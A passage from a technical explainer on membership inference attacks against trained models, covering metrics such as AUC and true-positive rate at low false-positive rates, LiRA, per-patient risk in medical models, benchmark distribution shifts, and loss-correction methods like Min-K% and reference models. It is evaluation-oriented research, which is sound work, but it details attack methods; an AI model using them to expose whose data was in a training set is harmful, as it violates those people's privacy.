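where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates.

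The attack with an AUC of 0.68 catches 4.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. With equal numbers of members and non-members, 83% of the texts it flags are members. With the same model, threshold and AUC, but only 1,000 members among 100,000 candidate texts, it flags 48 members and 990 non-members, so its precision is under 5%.

A stronger attack with a stricter threshold does much better on the same pool. LiRA flagged 8.4% of members and 0.1% of non-members on the image classifier, rates that would flag 84 members and 99 non-members here. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA still caught 2.2% of members, which would mean flagging 22 members and about one non-member, for a precision of 96%.

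These calculations assume that the attacker can hit the intended false-positive rate. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) tested an attacker who had to set the threshold using only models trained for the purpose, without knowing which records the target model trained on, and the false-positive rate missed its target. For models trained with stronger measures against overfitting, and with members making up 10% of candidates or fewer, LiRA's precision often fell from nearly perfect to much lower levels. A small miss is enough to cause such a drop. If the false-positive rate in the example were 0.5% instead of 0.1%, the attack would flag 84 members and 495 non-members, and its precision would fall from 46% to 15%.

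Jebreel and Sánchez also trained their image classifiers and a model of shopping records repeatedly, with different random seeds and other variations. The set of records that LiRA flagged at a very strict threshold changed a lot from run to run, while the ranking of records by their scores was more stable. So if the true-positive rate is, say, 2%, the flagged records may differ between runs, and those missed in one run aren't necessarily safe. A developer who wants to remove the most vulnerable records can't reliably find them from one run.

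### Medical models

*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) measured the risk for individual patients directly. It covered seven datasets, including chest X-rays, mammograms, photographs of skin conditions, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. For each dataset, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 diagnostic models, each on a random half of the patients, so about 100 models had trained on any given record and about 100 had not.

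They then computed a separate AUC for every record, comparing many models on one record rather than many records under one model, as the usual AUC does. This AUC is the probability that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model that was not. They assumed that the confidence values, after a suitable transformation, are normally distributed in each group of models, so they could apply the formula above to the groups' means and variances. For a patient with several records, they took the highest AUC, since identifying one record is enough to identify the patient.

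When Knolle and colleagues pooled all records in the usual way, the AUC was not far from 0.5. But every dataset contained a small group of patients who were highly vulnerable, with an AUC close to 1 for some. In the skin dataset, the share of patients with an AUC of at least 0.95 was zero for the smallest model and 1 in 10,000 for a larger one of the same type. For a much larger model, which had already been trained on 14 million ordinary photographs, it was 1 in 10. (This dataset does not say which images belong to the same person, so they counted each image as a patient.)

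Taking the highest of several estimates exaggerates the risk somewhat. With 100 models on each side, the standard error is about 0.04 when the true AUC is 0.5. The mammography patients had about 18 images each, so a patient's highest AUC would typically be around 0.57 even if the attack could not detect any of the images. This effect is much too small to explain values of 0.95 and above.

Some groups were overrepresented among the vulnerable records. Among the 1% of emergency records with the highest AUC, patients insured through Medicaid, the American public programme for people with low incomes, appeared more than twice as often as in the whole dataset. Mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer were nearly thirteen times as frequent in the top 1% of their dataset as in the dataset overall. Most of the overrepresented groups were small, which fits the idea that a model has to memorize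 unusual cases because few others resemble them.

Knolle and colleagues conclude that auditors should report risk for each person, or at least for each record. "Privacy that only works on average has little meaning," Knolle says in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. Knolle's team thinks the remedy Carlini and colleagues proposed, the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, still misses the problem because it also pools all records. One fully exposed patient in 10,000 adds only 0.01 percentage points to that rate.

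The study shows that an attack can identify some individuals with near certainty even when its pooled AUC is close to 0.5. It does not show how many people a language model exposes to the loss-threshold attack, because it tested classifiers and its attacks used reference models. Repeating the study for large language models would be very expensive because the model would have to be trained hundreds of times.

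### Predicting a stronger attack from the AUC

There is a case for keeping the plain AUC, because it can help estimate how vulnerable a model is to LiRA without running LiRA. In *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models of five sizes, from 10 million to about 1 billion parameters, on roughly half a million web texts each. They measured the AUC of the loss-threshold attack on every model, then attacked it with LiRA, using 127 reference models. The AUC predicted LiRA's true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points.

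This saves a great deal of computation. For the largest model, Dodd and colleagues estimate that LiRA took 932 hours on one graphics processor and the loss measurements about five hours. Five models are not many, so they repeated the test with eight Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. LiRA would have taken too much computation for these models, so they replaced it with a less demanding attack that needed four reference models. The typical error was 0.024.

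This result seems to contradict Carlini and colleagues, who found that average measures were often only weakly related to success at strict thresholds. But they mostly compared different attacks on the same model, while Dodd and colleagues compare different models. Across models, the loss-threshold attack's AUC can rise and fall with the success of a better attack, even if the loss-threshold attack itself is useless for identifying members.

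Dodd and colleagues explain the link with a simple model, in which training lowers the loss on every member by about the same amount, δ. The loss-threshold attack has to detect δ against the full spread of losses, most of which comes from text difficulty. LiRA compares each text with itself, so it only has to detect δ against the variation in that text's loss from one training run to another. If σ is the full spread and σ_w the variation between runs, then

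AUC of the loss-threshold attack = Φ(δ / (σ√2))

true-positive rate of LiRA at 0.1% ≈ Φ(δ / σ_w − 3.09)

where 3.09 is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the top 0.1% of a normal distribution. Both expressions rise with δ. As long as σ and σ_w stay about the same from model to model, each value of the AUC corresponds to one value of LiRA's true-positive rate.

As an invented example, let δ be 0.02 nats, σ 0.3 and σ_w 0.01. The AUC is 0.52, but LiRA catches 14% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If δ doubles to 0.04, the AUC rises only to 0.54, while LiRA catches 82%. A small difference in an AUC near 0.5 can therefore go with a large difference in the share of members LiRA catches. The conversion also has to be worked out again for each kind of text, because with σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, a δ of 0.02 would give an AUC of 0.56 and leave LiRA's result unchanged.

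One could also predict LiRA's success from the tails of the loss distributions, but this works less well for symmetric distributions because few texts lie in the tails and a small shift hardly changes their number. Dodd and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 texts on each side, an estimate of δ/σ from the AUC is about three times as precise as one from the tails.

The reverse is true for image classifiers, whose losses are far from symmetric. Most images, whether members or not, have a loss near zero, and a minority of difficult non-members form a long tail of high losses. Difficult images that were in the training data are largely missing from this tail because the model has memorized them and predicts them well. LiRA identifies these images easily, since models that did not train on them predict them badly. The loss-threshold attack can't distinguish them from easy non-members, which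 is why it had so little success among the lowest losses in Carlini and colleagues' test.

The share of members that training has moved out of the tail determines how well LiRA does. The AUC also reflects the order of members and non-members among the easy images. That order depends on the design of the network and the length of training, and it hardly affects LiRA. Suppose 10% of non-members are in the tail, with higher losses than practically all members. If the remaining non-members have a higher loss than a random member half the time, the AUC is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. If they do so 60% of the time, the AUC is 0.64, although the tail is the same and LiRA would catch about as many members.

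For such models, Dodd and colleagues instead measure the share of non-members whose loss is higher than that of 99.9% of members. Across 37 combinations of network and dataset, this predicted LiRA's true-positive rate with a typical error of 0.036, compared with 0.068 for the AUC. To decide which measure to use, a developer can check whether the non-members' losses look like a normal distribution with the same spread as the members' losses, shifted by some amount. All five GPT-2 models passed this check easily, while the image classifiers' losses were much further from normal.

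The method is meant for developers, who have the training texts and comparable texts the model has not seen. It predicts a rate for the whole model and does not identify the exposed texts. It also relies on training affecting most members similarly. If a model has memorized one text in a thousand completely and learned nothing specific about the others, the loss distributions will look symmetric and the AUC will be at most about 0.5005, as in Carlini and colleagues' attack A.

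## Choosing members and non-members that differ only in training

In the calculations so far, we have mostly assumed that members and non-members differ only in whether the model trained on them. In practice, the two sets often also differ in date, topic, length or formatting. Researchers call this a distribution shift, and it can change the AUC by more than memorization does.

### Why the groups must come from the same distribution

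Suppose non-members are harder to predict than members by an average of s nats per token, even for a model that trained on neither group, and training lowers the loss on members by δ. The gap between the groups is then δ + s. Putting this into the earlier formula for normally distributed losses, with the same standard deviation σ in both groups, gives

AUC = Φ((δ + s) / (σ√2))

The earlier example, with σ at 0.3 and δ at 0.02, had an AUC of 0.52. If s is 0.1, the AUC rises to 0.61, but it would be 0.59 even if the model had never trained on any of the texts. A shift in the other direction can hide memorization. If s is −0.02, the AUC is exactly 0.5.

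Wang and colleagues give the extreme example of putting the words "The quick, brown fox jumps" in front of every training text and no other text, which would let an attacker identify nearly all members without using the model. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on benchmark contamination, calls this the "exchangeability problem" and concludes that most of the reported success of membership inference on language models comes from how researchers put together the sets of members and non-members.

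A researcher can check for a shift between members and non-members with a blind baseline, a classifier that guesses membership from the text alone. If its AUC is clearly above 0.5, the two groups differ in some way that has nothing to do with the model.

### WikiMIA and the problem with dates

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) introduced WikiMIA, a benchmark built from Wikipedia pages about events. The members are 394 pages from before 2017, since many developers train on Wikipedia. The non-members are 394 pages created after the start of 2023. Models released before then can't have trained on the non-members, so researchers can use the benchmark even on models whose training data is secret. The loss-threshold attack had an AUC of 0.61 on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and 0.71 on Meta's LLaMA with 65 billion.

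However, pages from the two periods also mention different years. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) first tried a rule that classifies a text as a member if the latest date it mentions is before 2023. At a false-positive rate of 5%, this rule identified 52.3% of members, while the best published attack, which had access to a model, identified 43.2%. They then trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order, on 80% of the texts. On the remaining texts, it identified 94.7% of members at the same false-positive rate.

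In their survey *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) measured an AUC of about 0.99 for a similar classifier on WikiMIA. The classifier's most useful words included "2014", "2022" and "2023".

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested whether date differences help the loss-threshold attack, which a blind classifier's success does not prove. They used Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, and compared members from the Pile's Wikipedia articles with two sets of non-members. On the largest model, the loss AUC was 0.516 when the non-members were Wikipedia articles from the Pile's own test set, and 0.680 when they were Wikipedia articles created from August 2023 onwards. The AUC also rose on a model with only 160 million parameters, from 0.504 to 0.643.

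The shift would also mislead an attacker who used the recent articles to set a threshold. On the largest model, the threshold that flagged 5% of those articles as members flagged 23.8% of the non-members from the Pile's test set.

In the original WikiMIA experiments, Shi, Ajith and colleagues also tested texts that ChatGPT had reworded. The loss AUC hardly changed, going from 0.71 to 0.72 on the largest LLaMA model. This suggests that the attack wasn't mainly detecting memorized wording, because rewording should then have weakened it. A difference in period and topic would survive rewording.

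### Shifts that careful matching missed

Das and colleagues examined eight evaluation datasets, and a blind method did better than the best published attack on every one. The table gives true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 1% for five of the others.

| Dataset | Members | Non-members | Measure | Best attack | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookMIA | Books GPT-3 had memorized | Books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
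| arXiv, all months | Papers from before March 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | Rate | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, adjacent months | Papers from February 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | Rate | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Project Gutenberg | Old books added to the site before February 2019 | Old books added later | Rate | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI | Images with English captions | Images with machine-translated captions | Rate | 2.5% | 8.9% |

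Some margins are tiny, and Das and colleagues had to collect similar data themselves for the month-by-month arXiv data and the Gutenberg books because the originals were not public. But researchers had tried to remove the shift from several of these datasets. The Gutenberg books, for example, all date from 1850 to 1910, so members and non-members have similar publication dates. However, Project Gutenberg had changed the text it adds at the start of each book, such as links that used to end in ".htm" and now ended in ".html", and a blind classifier could use such details to tell members from non-members.

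Removing the added text helps only partly. Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last 10% of each book, and their blind classifier still had an AUC of 0.89. The books that volunteers added later contained fewer old spellings and fewer racial slurs.

In LAION-MI, a dataset of images and captions, the captions of members and non-members were chosen to be hard to tell apart on average, but unusual captions still identified some members. A few of the members' original captions contained Russian letters or non-breaking spaces, which the program that translated the non-members' captions almost never produced. Matching the averages of two groups can therefore leave the extremes easy to separate, and the true-positive rate at a strict threshold depends on the extremes.

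Newer benchmarks have similar problems. *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) reports a blind baseline with an AUC of 0.999 on WikiMIA-24, an updated version of WikiMIA, where the best published attack had reached 0.998. On another version, WikiMIA-hard, the attack did better than the blind baseline, with 0.640 against 0.577. Researchers also still use the old datasets. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), for example, evaluates a new method on WikiMIA and on Stack Exchange posts split by date, as well as on a benchmark without a date split.

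### The same mistake with audio

In *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) found the same problem with models that take recordings as input. Their attack combined 30 measures of the model's confidence, including perplexity. On LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings of people reading aloud, it separated training recordings from test recordings with an AUC of 0.938 for one model. But a blind classifier that used only acoustic properties, such as pitch and loudness, had an AUC of 0.998.

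On two datasets where blind classifiers did no better than chance, the attack's AUC was between 0.49 and 0.52. Dong and colleagues also tested the attack on pairs of datasets, using only recordings the model had trained on. There were no non-members to find, but for some pairs the AUC was 1.0 because the attack had learned to tell the datasets apart.

### MIMIR and the random split of the Pile

The simplest way to avoid a shift is to use texts that the developer set aside at random before training. The Pile comes with such a test set, and Duan and colleagues used it to build the MIMIR benchmark. They took 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from each of seven sources, such as Wikipedia, arXiv and GitHub, and cut the texts to at most 200 words. They also removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data.

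On a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, the loss AUC was between 0.485 and 0.527 for six of the sources. GitHub was the exception, at 0.678. For a sample of 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members from the whole Pile, the AUC was 0.513. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, this is about three standard errors above 0.5, so the difference is probably not due to chance. Removing overlapping non-members could explain some or all of it.

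These 2024 results changed how researchers interpreted the earlier high scores. Duan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low AUCs. First, the models were trained on a huge amount of data for only about one epoch. Duan and colleagues support this with a separate set of models, in which the AUC rose with the number of epochs. Second, many non-members share a lot of text with members.

### Near-duplicates and blurred membership

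Duan and colleagues measured this overlap as the percentage of each non-member's seven-word sequences that also occur in the training data. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia, 41.0% for medical papers and 76.9% for GitHub, where programmers copy licence notices and standard functions from one project to another. The matching sequences can come from many documents, so a high overlap doesn't mean that the model was trained on the whole text.

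Overlap between members and non-members makes a low AUC ambiguous. If a model trained on most of the phrases in a non-member, its loss on that text may be almost as low as its loss on a member. The AUC will then be close to 0.5, even if the model has memorized those phrases thoroughly.

Whether to remove overlapping texts depends on the purpose of the test. Meeus and colleagues note that researchers studying memorization may want as little overlap as possible. But a test of whether a developer used a particular book has to account for the book's famous lines appearing all over the internet.

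A non-member can also contain the same information as a member. Duan and colleagues give the example of a confidential plan, "Product launch in Q2, 2025". A model that retained this as "Q2 2025 release" would leak the same information, but the standard definition counts the second phrase as a non-member. They had GPT-4 paraphrase members and ran the loss-threshold attack with a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary non-members. It flagged only 0.2% of the paraphrased Wikipedia texts and 0.5% of the paraphrased arXiv texts. A low loss AUC therefore doesn't rule out that a model retained the content of its training texts but not their wording.

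### Why cleaning only the non-members causes a shift

Deleting non-members that resemble training texts reduces overlap, but it also makes members and non-members differ in more than training. If a document and its near-copy are on opposite sides of the split, this removes the non-member and keeps the member. Repetitive documents therefore become rarer among non-members than among members. Since repetitive text is easy to predict, the remaining non-members have a higher loss under almost any model.

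Filtering by overlap works badly on GitHub, where most files overlap so much with others that even a lenient filter leaves mainly unusual ones. For example, one file that remained in MIMIR's GitHub data was a news article in Burmese rather than code.

MIMIR has a lenient version, which removes non-members if more than 80% of their 13-word sequences occur in the training data, and a strict version, which removes them if more than 20% of their seven-word sequences do. Meeus and colleagues ran a blind classifier on both. The table compares the classifier's AUC with the AUC that Duan and colleagues measured for the loss-threshold method on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model.

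| Source | Blind AUC, lenient filter | Loss AUC, lenient filter | Blind AUC, strict filter | Loss AUC, strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| PubMed Central | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| arXiv | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Wikipedia | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Web pages | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The two AUCs rise together, although the blind classifier doesn't use the model. This doesn't prove that both methods pick out the same texts. Some of the increase in the loss AUC may be real, because the strict filter also removes non-members that partly appeared in the training data, but we can't tell how much from these results. Duan and colleagues present the strict filter as an experiment and advise against using it to build benchmarks.

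Removing duplicates from only the training data causes the opposite problem. Some Pythia models were trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates, but nobody removed duplicates from the test set in the same way. Wang and colleagues point out that the two sets therefore no longer have the same distribution. If the test set contains more repetitive, easy texts, this could lower the AUC.

### Assigning texts at random before training

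The soundest design is to choose the training texts at random. Apart from sampling error, this balances date, topic, length and any differences that nobody thought to measure. Meeus and colleagues' blind classifier had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.55 for the seven sources on texts taken directly from the Pile's random split, compared with up to 0.86 after strict filtering.

Das and colleagues also recommend DataComp-LM, whose developers trained models on random samples from a pool of 240 trillion tokens. The developers usually filtered the sample before training, so a researcher has to apply the same filter to the non-members.

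Researchers can also write new texts and insert a random half of them into the training data. CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, was trained on 3 trillion tokens that included artificial sequences of this kind. Meeus and colleagues compared these with sequences that came from the same generator but were left out of the training data. For sequences of 100 tokens, the blind AUC was 0.54 (standard deviation 0.04). The loss AUC was 0.51 for sequences that appeared 10 times in the training data, 0.54 for those that appeared 100 times, and 0.59 for those that appeared 1,000 times.

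This design nearly eliminates overlap and lets researchers control the number of repetitions. Its weakness is that the sequences were deliberately strange, and models memorize strange text more readily than ordinary text. An experiment on OLMo 2 (described in a later section) avoids this problem by using coin flips to decide which documents to include in training.

### Removing duplicates before the split

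Random assignment can still put a document in the training set and its near-copy in the test set. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers remove duplicates from the whole corpus before dividing it at random. Each remaining document then has the same chance of becoming a member, and few non-members have a near-copy in the training data.

The developer needs to remove duplicates before splitting the data into training and test sets, and therefore before training the model. After training, it is too late to remove them from the training data, and removing them from the test set alone causes the shift described above. Even deduplicating before the split leaves some overlap, because different documents share quotations and stock phrases.

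### Splitting the training data at a checkpoint

For models that already exist, Wang and colleagues devised a substitute in CheckMIABench. Developers usually shuffle their training data before the first pass and save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. A checkpoint has trained on the data that came before it but not on the data that came after, so the earlier texts can serve as members and the later ones as non-members. Because the order was random, both groups come from the same distribution, and any removal of duplicates before the shuffle affected them equally.

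Wang and colleagues applied this to Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which were trained for 143,000 steps, or about one and a half epochs. They used the checkpoint at step 97,000, near the end of the first epoch, and drew members from the steps before it and non-members from the next 1,500 steps. They could not draw non-members from later steps because those repeated texts from the first epoch.

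To check for a shift, they represented the texts in four ways, from simple word counts to the output of the language model BERT. For each representation, they trained three kinds of classifier on 4,000 members and 4,000 non-members, tested them on 1,000 of each, and reported the best blind AUC. These AUCs ranged from 0.490 to 0.505.

The loss-threshold attack had AUCs between 0.506 and 0.513 on the five Pythia models, with a standard error of about 0.013. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it identified only 0.6 to 0.7% of members. None of the other five attacks had an AUC significantly above 0.5 either. On the OLMo 7B checkpoint at step 400,000, the loss AUC was 0.505 and the blind AUCs were between 0.491 and 0.496.

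The benchmark shows that these attacks barely distinguish members from non-members when the two groups differ only in training, but the models may still have memorized some of their training data. An AUC of 0.513 with a standard error of 0.013 is compatible with a true value from about 0.49 to 0.54.

The design also has weaknesses. Developers cut and combine documents into blocks of fixed length before shuffling, so parts of one long document can end up on both sides of the checkpoint. The model has then already trained on part of a document that also supplies non-members. Duan and colleagues found that texts a model had trained on recently were slightly easier to identify than older ones. Wang and colleagues drew members evenly from all 97,000 steps, so most were not recent, and the AUC would probably be a little higher for members from the last few hundred steps.

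A checkpoint split requires the training data, the checkpoints and the exact training order, which the developers of models such as Llama and Qwen have not published. It also fails if the developer changed the mix of data during training, for example by saving the best texts for the end.

### When random assignment is impossible

A researcher who knows only when the training data ends may do best to compare texts from just before and just after that date. Meeus and colleagues did this with arXiv papers from February and March 2023 and OpenLLaMA, a model with public training data. The blind AUC was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for an earlier dataset with a wider range of dates. But even texts one month apart can differ. Das and colleagues found that papers from March were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released in March, or a label for submissions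 to a conference with a March deadline. The method also needs a source that publishes a lot every month, which rules out most kinds of books.

Researchers can also match the two groups after training. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, first selected non-members with little overlap with OLMo 2's training data. They then searched that data for a set of members with the same number of texts, nearly the same total length, and similar dates and word frequencies. They took members from just above the quality cutoff and non-members from just below it in sources that OLMo 2's developers had filtered by quality.

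A bag-of-words classifier had an average AUC of 0.50 on the resulting groups. On pretraining data, the loss AUC was 0.54 for the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters and 0.58 for the one with 32 billion. These are averages over four sources with about 150 to 270 texts in each group, so the standard error is about 0.016, and chance would not easily explain values this high. When Shi, Xiang and colleagues deliberately mismatched the groups, the AUCs of the attacks they tested changed by up to 0.42.

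CheckMIABench's results were near chance. The results here may differ because less overlap made real memorization easier to detect, or because the matching missed some other difference between members and non-members. Only the non-members had to pass the overlap filter, so the members can still include texts with near-copies elsewhere in the training data, and similar word frequencies don't rule this out. The two benchmarks also use different models and texts, so we can't tell which explanation is right from the results alone.

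### Checking a comparison group

Before interpreting an AUC, a researcher can make three checks:

- Run a blind baseline on the same texts, training the classifier on one part and testing it on another. Excerpts by one author should stay in the same part, because the classifier may otherwise recognize the author. With this precaution, Das and colleagues' AUC on BookMIA fell from 0.914 to 0.803, which is still far above chance. It is worth trying several kinds of classifier and looking at strict thresholds too. A result near 0.5 is reassuring but not conclusive, since a better classifier might find a difference.
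- Compare lengths, dates and sources. Both groups should have the same mix of sources and similar distributions of token counts, not just similar averages. For dates, the day on which someone added a text to a website can matter as much as the day of publication, as the Gutenberg books show.
- Search for overlaps with the training data, and compare the non-members with texts that the developer held out at random. Duan and colleagues found an average overlap of 39.3% for held-out arXiv papers but only 22.7% for papers from August 2020, just after the Pile's data ends. A difference this large suggests that the non-members are not representative. For members, the count should exclude the document itself, which would otherwise always overlap completely.

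If the blind baseline finds a difference, it is usually better to choose a new comparison group. Requiring the attack to beat the baseline is only a partial remedy. On WikiMIA, where the blind AUC is 0.99, even an attack that detected real memorization would have almost no room to do better. An attack can also beat a weak baseline by exploiting a difference that the baseline missed.

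## Correcting the loss for how hard a text is to predict

With a single loss threshold, text that is easy for any model to predict looks like training data, even when members and non-members are well matched. Matching makes the two groups equally difficult on average, but each still contains easy and hard texts.

Suppose a model never trained on a certain company's privacy notice, but trained on thousands of notices with similar wording. Its loss on the notice is 1.1 nats per token. It did train on a technical paper full of rare terms, and its loss on the paper is 3.2. Any threshold high enough to catch the paper also flags the notice. A reference model that trained on neither text shows how difficult each one is:

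| Text | In the training data? | Target model's loss | Reference model's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy notice | No | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Technical paper | Yes | 3.2 | 3.5 | −0.3 |

The raw loss ranks the notice as the likelier member, while the difference ranks the paper first.

Subtracting an estimate of difficulty only helps if the estimate is good. If the losses of the two models have the same standard deviation σ across texts and a correlation of ρ, their difference has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)). In the earlier example, with a σ of 0.3 and a training effect of 0.02 nats, the raw loss had an AUC of 0.52. If ρ is 0.99, the standard deviation falls to 0.042 and the AUC rises to 0.63. If ρ is 0.5, the standard deviation stays at 0.3 and the AUC doesn't change, and if ρ is lower than that, the correction makes the attack worse.

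### Compressed length and lowercase text

The cheapest estimate of difficulty comes from zlib, a general-purpose compression program that shortens a file mainly by replacing repeated strings with pointers to earlier ones. The attacker divides the loss by the compressed length:

zlib score = loss(x) / compressed length of x

A low score indicates membership, because the model's loss on the text is then low relative to the text's compressed size. The method needs no second model and takes almost no extra time.

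However, zlib only detects patterns within the text. The sentences in a privacy notice may appear on thousands of websites, but if the notice does not repeat itself, it compresses about as well as any other prose. For the zlib score to rank the two example texts correctly, the paper's compressed length would have to be at least 2.9 times the notice's. Compressed length also grows with the length of the text, while the loss is an average per token, so long texts look more like members unless the attacker cuts all texts to the same length.

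Another cheap correction compares the text with a lowercase copy of itself:

lowercase score = loss(x) − loss(x in lowercase)

If the model has memorized the exact text, including its capitals, the lowercase copy should have a much higher loss than the original, and the score should be strongly negative. Computing the loss of the copy takes one more pass through the model. But much source code contains few capitals, so lowercasing hardly changes it, while a text full of names changes a lot even if the model never trained on it. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, the lowercase score had an average AUC of 0.619 on WikiMIA across five models, compared with 0.645 for the raw loss.

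### Perturbed copies

The neighbourhood attack compares the text with slightly altered copies, called neighbours. The attacker can make these by replacing a few words with alternatives from a masked language model.

neighbourhood score = loss(x) − average loss on the neighbours of x

If the text is merely easy to predict, the model's loss should be almost as low on the neighbours as on the original. The loss should be noticeably higher on the neighbours if the model has memorized the exact wording.

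The main drawback is the extra computation. In *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) used 25 neighbours per text. Scoring 1,000 arXiv texts took about 500 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with about 25 minutes for the raw loss.

The result also depends on the replacements. An awkward word raises the loss whether or not the model trained on the original text, and some texts are harder to alter naturally than others. Changing only a few words can raise the loss too little, because a model that memorized the surrounding phrases still predicts most of the copy well.

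### Min-K%

Shi, Ajith and colleagues introduced Min-K% in the same paper as WikiMIA. The attacker averages the loss over only the k% of tokens with the lowest predicted probabilities, where k is usually 20. The idea is that an unseen text tends to contain a few very unlikely tokens, while a memorized text does not. In the earlier four-token example, setting k to 50 would keep only the losses of 1.39 and 2.30 nats, giving a score of 1.85 instead of 1.15.

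Min-K% needs no more access or computation than the raw loss. But it does not estimate how hard a text is to predict, and the attacker still compares every text with the same threshold. The technical paper's rare terms would dominate its score and make it look even less like a member. The score is also noisier on short texts because it uses fewer tokens.

### Min-K%++ and its fall on memorized text

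Min-K%++ compares each token's log-probability with the average log-probability at that position:

z = (ln p(true token) − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average of ln p over all tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability, and σ is the standard deviation of ln p with the same weights. The attacker averages the lowest k% of the z values, and a high average indicates membership. This corrects for positions where many continuations are plausible, since a low probability for the true token is normal there. The method requires the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, while the raw loss requires only the probability of the true token.

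The score has a flaw that is easiest to see when only two tokens are possible. If the true token has a probability of p, then z is √((1 − p)/p) when p is above 0.5 and −√((1 − p)/p) when it is below:

| Probability of the true token | z |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | −9.95 |
| 0.10 | −3.00 |
| 0.40 | −1.22 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 |

The score z rises at first with the true token's probability p, but falls once p exceeds 0.5. As p approaches 1, the true token makes up almost the whole distribution, so its log-probability is barely above the average. This difference, the numerator of z, approaches zero faster than σ does. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues show that with a full vocabulary, z approaches √((1 − p)/p) almost regardless of how the remaining probability is divided.

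A completely memorized passage therefore has a score near zero, lower than a passage to whose tokens the model assigns only fairly high probabilities. Averaging only the lowest 20% of values reduces this problem, because in ordinary text those values are mostly negative and the memorized passage still ranks higher. The problem is worse for a short span such as a name, where 20% may be a single token. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore average over the whole span. In their experiments with diagnoses from clinical cases, this version became erratic once the training loss was close to zero.

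### Subtracting a reference model's loss

The reference-model score is the difference from the opening example:

reference score = loss of the target model on x − loss of the reference model on x

This is the same as subtracting log-likelihoods and reversing the sign. With an existing reference model, Chang and colleagues needed about 50 minutes to run the attack on the 1,000 texts, twice as long as with the raw loss. Training a suitable reference from scratch can take as much compute as training the target, so attackers usually use a model that is already available. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues mention three common choices: the base model that the developer fine-tuned, a smaller model from the target's family, and a model whose developers used similar public data.

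An available reference model may have trained on the text in question. The free-energy paper used the 70-million-parameter Pythia model as the reference for larger Pythia models, although all of them trained on the Pile. The score then measures how much better the larger model predicts a text than the smaller one, which is a poor indicator of membership. On GitHub files, its AUC was between 0.35 and 0.45 for all five target models. This is probably because the members were more repetitive than the non-members, so even the small model predicted them well and the larger model had less room to improve.

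A reference model that differs too much from the target adds noise, because the two models' losses are only weakly correlated. If the models use different tokenizers, the attacker has to compare total losses or losses per character instead of losses per token.

Chang and colleagues used StableLM, a 3-billion-parameter model from another family, as the reference model. On web pages from MIMIR, the reference score's AUC rose from 0.50 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.67 for the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. On the largest model, the raw loss had an AUC of 0.58, and a blind baseline had 0.55. This suggests that the reference score detected some memorization that the raw loss did not. But the non-members had passed MIMIR's strict overlap filter, so a difference between members and non-members that the blind baseline did not detect may also have contributed.

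### LiRA

A single reference model gives one estimate of a text's difficulty, but does not show how much the loss would vary if the developer repeated the training. LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack by Carlini and colleagues, measures this variation for each text. It works as follows:

1. The attacker collects texts from the same distribution as the target's training data and trains many models on random halves of them, copying the target's design and training procedure. About half of the models train on any given text.
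2. For the text in question, the attacker computes the loss under every model and separates the "in" models, which trained on it, from the "out" models, which did not.
3. The attacker fits a normal distribution to each group of losses.
4. The attacker computes the target's loss on the text and divides its probability density under the "in" distribution by its density under the "out" distribution. A high ratio indicates membership.

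For the technical paper, suppose the "in" models have an average loss of 3.22 nats and the "out" models 3.50, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. The target's loss of 3.2 is then about 88 times as likely under the "in" distribution as under the "out" distribution. For the privacy notice, suppose the averages are 1.08 and 1.10, both with a standard deviation of 0.02. The target's loss of 1.10 is then only 0.61 times as likely under the "in" distribution, which is weak evidence that the notice was not in the training data. The attack treats a difference of 0.02 nats differently for the two texts because it is one standard deviation for the notice but only a fifth of one for the paper.

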